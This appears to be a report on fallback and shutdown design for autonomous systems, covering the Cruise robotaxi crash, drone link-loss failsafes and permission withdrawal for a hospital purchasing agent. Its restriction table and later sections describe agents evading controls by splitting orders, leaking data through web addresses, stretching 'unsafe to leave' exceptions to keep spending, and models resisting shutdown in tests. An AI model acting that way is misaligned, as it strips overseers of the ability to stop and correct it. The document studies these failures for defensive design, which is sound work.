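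### When pulling over was the mistake

In the collision of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi did most of its avoidable harm by moving again after it had stopped. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from reports that Cruise commissioned. Another driver had knocked a pedestrian into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again with her underneath.

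After a collision, a Cruise car dragged a woman 20 feet because it was trying to pull over. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explained that the software chose between pulling over and staying still according to the type of collision, and that it had mistaken this one for a side impact. The car reached 7.7 miles an hour while dragging her, although a camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. It stopped because one of its wheels was slipping, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

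Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for them, and suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly. Waiting can also cause problems, as it did during the San Francisco power cut, but a car that has just hit something it can't identify has a much stronger reason to stay still than one at a dark traffic light.

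Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the car where it was. It estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Koopman recommends assuming that the commissioned reports, which are partly redacted, present Cruise as favourably as possible.

The European rules would not clearly have prevented this. After a crash, a vehicle must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition, which can involve pulling over. Its safety must be confirmed before it resumes normal operation, but its own self-checks can be enough. The investigators found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car, so it might well have passed a self-check. The error was in how the car interpreted its surroundings, which a test of its components would not have shown.

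### What a drone does when it loses its link

A drone that cuts its motors falls, so its operator chooses in advance what it will do if it loses contact. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, part of the manual for a widely used autopilot, lists the options for what the drone does after a set delay: nothing, hold position, return, land, disarm the motors or terminate the flight.

Hovering suits a short interruption over a clear area, but it uses up the battery. According to DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, the company's drones may hold their position until the battery runs low if they lose their link while paused and the operator has disabled the link-loss response. By then they may not have enough power to get home. High wind can also stop a drone from holding its position.

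A drone that loses its link can also land, but this is dangerous when it doesn't know what is below. AAIB's *DJI Matrice M210 v1, Battery communication warning appeared and control lost*, a summary from Britain's air accident investigators, describes a police drone that wind carried out of its pilot's sight over Poole, in southern England, in November 2020. The drone lost contact, began to land by itself when its battery ran low, and hit the wall of a house. AAIB (2023) describes another drone, flying over a building site near Preston, that rapidly lost battery power, began an automatic landing and struck a bystander. That drone had not lost its link first, but an automatic landing after link loss carries the same risk to people below.

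Returning home works as a fallback if the drone knows where home is and can get there, but it is of little use if it relies on the part that has failed. In January 2018, a drone struggling in high wind over Brixton, in London, tried to return automatically. This set off a software error that made it descend in the wrong place and hit a tree, according to the AAIB. In Sydney, a compass failure made a drone unresponsive, and it flew into a hotel window. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety bureau, found that the same failure had disabled the return-to-home function, although nothing had triggered that function during the flight.

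Returning home can also be wrong when a drone's link still works but it has lost a permission. If officials close the airspace between the drone and its home, the shortest route back crosses the area it may no longer enter. Landing at a site the operator has already checked would be better.

When several faults occur at once, a drone following PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* takes the most severe action, so if one fault would trigger a return and another a landing, it lands. This rule is simple and predictable, but it assumes that the more severe action is safer, which may not be true over a motorway.

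### A ladder of restrictions for software agents

A software agent usually has more options than a drone, because its operator can withdraw permissions one at a time. The operator can arrange these options as a ladder of degraded modes, each a reduced set of actions that the agent keeps. For the purchasing agent, the ladder might look like this:

| Mode | What the agent may still do | When it fits | How it can fail |
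|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower limits | Place orders up to $2,000 with existing suppliers | The hospital wants to reduce its possible losses | The agent splits a large order into small ones |
| Approval for each action | Prepare orders for a person to release | People doubt the agent's judgement | The person falls behind or approves without reading |
| Read-only work | Check stock and prices, and draft orders | Nobody should spend for now | The agent's searches reveal private information |
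| Finishing only | Take listed steps to close work that is already open | The agent should take on nothing new | The agent treats new work as unfinished work |
| Full stop | Nothing | Someone has stolen the agent's login, or it is causing serious harm | Staff can't finish what it has left |

The hospital should choose a mode based on why it is restricting the agent. If it is short of cash, a lower spending limit is enough. If a thief has the agent's login, even read-only access is too much, because the thief can read the hospital's supplier contracts.

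Each mode needs rules that block the easy ways around it. A $2,000 limit per order does little without a daily limit, since the agent could split a $6,000 order for gloves into three orders of $2,000. Read-only access needs a list of approved websites, because an agent that fetches a web page can send information out in the page's address. Zhou and Zhang note that a cached result can survive the loss of access to its source, so withdrawing permission to read a file doesn't remove what the agent has already copied from it.

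No common standard defines modes like these for software agents the way J3016 defines a car's stopped state. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced by American legislators on 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents, according to McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*.

### What to do with unfinished actions

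A new mode determines what the agent may start, but somebody also has to deal with its in-flight actions. They fall into four groups:

- **Cancel:** the action has not taken effect, and whoever would carry it out can confirm that it won't. A draft order belongs here.
- **Compensate:** the action has taken effect, but another action can offset it. The hospital can return goods for a refund.
- **Complete:** stopping halfway would be worse than finishing. An agent that has moved half of a ward's stock records to a new database should usually move the rest.
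- **Report:** nobody can undo the action. If the agent has emailed a confidential price to the wrong supplier, the hospital can only tell the people affected.

An action can move from one group to another within minutes. Zhu and Wang point out that an operator can often discard a task an agent has only proposed, but an accepted task may already be in a durable queue, and a task close to completion may finish before the cancellation reaches it. For example, an order for gloves can be cancellable at noon, refundable at one o'clock and irreversible once nurses have opened the boxes.

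If nobody knows which stage an action has reached, the agent should find out before it repeats the order or asks for a refund. A unique reference number on each order lets the agent check its status without placing another.

#### Compensating transactions

Computer scientists have a standard method for undoing a chain of actions. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a long transaction made of smaller steps, each paired with a compensating step. Suppose the agent reserves a patient monitor, books a courier and then pays:

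1. Reserve the monitor. To compensate, release the reservation.
2. Book the courier. To compensate, cancel the booking.
3. Pay the supplier. To compensate, request a refund.

If the agent loses its permission after step 2, the system cancels the courier and then releases the monitor. It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones.

Compensation doesn't restore the world exactly as it was. The courier may charge a cancellation fee, and another hospital may have bought a worse monitor because this one was reserved. Compensating steps can also fail, for instance if the supplier refuses a refund. Some actions have no compensating step, so a well-designed agent leaves these until last, when fewer steps remain that could be interrupted.

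Revocation makes compensation harder, because compensating actions also need permission. If the finance office disables the agent's only login, the agent can't cancel the courier either. The hospital could give the agent a separate permission that covers only cancellations, or have staff make them. Refunds should go only to the account that made the payment, because otherwise a thief in control of the agent could use them to steal.

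Zhu and Wang's procedure for closing off an old authorisation does not reverse actions that have already taken effect.

### Three orders at the hospital

Suppose the finance office learns at 2 pm that a faulty scanner has been undercounting the hospital's stock since the weekend. The purchasing agent may be buying things the hospital already has, so the office withdraws permission to spend from the agent and its sub-agents. The agent moves to finishing-only mode, in which it may ask suppliers about existing orders and withdraw offers they haven't accepted.

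Three orders are open. The agent has paid $1,800 for gloves. It has submitted a $3,200 order for intravenous tubing but has not paid or heard back. The ordering sub-agent is negotiating with another supplier over about $2,500 of syringes.

| Time | Gloves | Tubing | Syringes | Who records and tells whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | Supplier has the money and is packing | Supplier has not replied | Sub-agent has made an offer | Payment system logs the withdrawal and its reason; finance office tells the supplies manager |
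| 2:01 | No change | Payment system will reject payment | Payment system will reject payment | Payment system lists open orders and sends the list to the manager |
| 2:05 | No change | Supplier confirms the order and will ship at 4:00 | Sub-agent withdraws the offer; supplier confirms | Agent logs both replies and tells the manager |
| 2:40 | Manager finds two months' supply and requests a refund | Manager finds one day's supply and decides to keep the order | Manager finds enough stock and closes the matter | Manager records the counts and decisions, and tells the finance office |
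| 4:00 | Supplier agrees to refund $1,620 after a 10% fee | Supplier ships; finance office pays by hand | No order remains | Finance office records the refund due and the payment |

The hospital has compensated for the gloves, completed the tubing order and cancelled the syringes. During the negotiation, the sub-agent also told the supplier the highest price the hospital would pay, which the hospital can only report, not undo. The manager will have to remember that disclosure next time. If the supplier had accepted the offer at 1:59, the hospital might also have had to honour a contract or negotiate its way out of it.

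The agent couldn't have sorted these orders correctly alone. It would have consulted the faulty stock count and concluded that the hospital needed everything, so the manager had to look at the shelves.

The European rules for automated vehicles are a good model for the log. A vehicle must record when a minimal risk manoeuvre starts, when the vehicle has stopped, and any requests to or from a remote operator, along with the reason, time, place and software version. The manufacturer must protect these records from manipulation. The hospital should likewise protect its main log by keeping it in the payment system, where the agent can't edit it.

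### Giving the permission back

The European rules also require a vehicle to stay in its minimal risk condition until it or a person has confirmed that the cause has gone. The hospital should require a person's confirmation, because the agent had no way of noticing the scanner fault. Before the finance office restores the permission:

- someone has repaired the scanner and checked a sample of its counts by hand
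- every order that was open at 2 pm has a known outcome
- the agent has discarded its old shopping list and recalculated what the hospital needs
- the payment system has issued a new permission, so that approvals given under the old one stay invalid

The office can then return the permission in stages. The agent might need approval for every order for the first two days, work alone up to $2,000 for the next week, and then get its $10,000 limit back. The stages also prevent it from placing several days of postponed orders at once.

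Shajari's trading agent regained its authority automatically when the market returned to normal, whereas the ISO standard rules out an automatic return for cars. Automatic recovery seems reasonable when something outside the agent measures the condition reliably and a mistake would do little harm. It is a poor choice after an unexplained fault, which may remain after the symptoms stop.

A very brief fault may not justify a suspension. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers automated parking. If a temporary location error makes a car seem to have left its approved area, the regulation lets the car continue once it has confirmed its position. But if damage or misuse is recognised, the car must go straight to the minimal risk condition.

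### When finishing safely becomes a way to continue

If an agent may finish whatever is "unsafe to leave", it can justify finishing almost anything. In a hospital, for example, nearly every purchase has some connection to patient safety. An agent may stretch the exception because it gives too much weight to its task, even if it has no bad intentions. In shutdown tests, most leading models complied once researchers gave them clear instructions, but some continued to resist.

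The operator should therefore write the exception before anything goes wrong. An archived manual from DroneUp, a drone delivery company, shows how specific the exception can be. If a drone loses contact while lowering a package, it follows preset time limits. After 45 seconds, it checks the winch and returns home if the winch is locked. If not, it allows 30 seconds for the delivery to finish, then tries to retract the line and waits another 30. If the winch still hasn't locked after 105 seconds in total, the drone sends a command to unspool the line and returns home.

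As an exception, the European rules let an operator ask a stopped vehicle to move to a better place nearby, at no more than 6 kilometres an hour. The Cruise car reached about 12 kilometres an hour while it was pulling over.

The payment system could allow the purchasing agent an exception only for orders whose reference numbers the system had recorded before the withdrawal. Otherwise the agent could treat its drafts as orders already in progress, and with 40 drafts of $10,000 each, it could spend $400,000 after losing its permission. Each exception should also name the payee, set a maximum amount, expire within a few hours and work only once. The agent can request an exception, but the payment system decides whether the request fits the rules.

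These rules will sometimes be too strict. An urgent order may be missing from the list, or a supplier may change its bank details on the same afternoon. A person then has to decide, which works only if someone who knows how to buy the drug without the agent is available.

### Can people take over?

People need time to understand a situation before they can take charge of it. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control from an automated car. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 780 metres in 26 seconds. A purchasing manager taking over from an agent has more time but also more to learn, such as which orders the agent has placed, which suppliers it was talking to and why it chose them.

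Skills can fade as well. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the difference.

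Practice may matter more for some skills than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that they still flew fairly well by hand, but many had trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. If purchasing is similar, the manager will remember how to fill in an order form but may no longer know how many syringes the hospital uses in a week.

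Staff numbers are a simpler problem. Suppose the agent places 60 orders a day. If a person needs 4 minutes to check an order the agent has prepared, approving all 60 takes 4 hours. If a person needs 12 minutes to place an order without the agent, placing all 60 takes 12 hours, more than one manager can do in a day. A hospital that cut its purchasing team when it introduced the agent could therefore manage the approval mode, but could not manage if the agent stopped completely, unless it postponed all non-urgent orders.

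Having people available helps only if they share what they know. Cruise's remote contractors saw and heard the collision within seconds, but Koopman finds no sign that they called the emergency services, who learned of it from a bystander. More than six hours passed before anyone messaged the company's crisis team to say clearly that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. The company had a written response plan, but staff didn't follow it because it was "too manually intensive".

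McEachran argues that organisations must plan for an AI shutdown. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit in June suggests that at least one company had no easy substitute for the model it lost. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider moving dependent operations to a backup, but a hospital can't assume that a suitable backup will exist.

The hospital can prepare fairly cheaply. Its staff need their own logins to supplier accounts, a printed list of essential items and normal quantities, and suppliers' phone numbers. They should also practise, perhaps by doing the purchasing themselves one day every three months. If they can't place the urgent orders by the end of that day, the hospital should hire or train more people before giving the agent more tasks.
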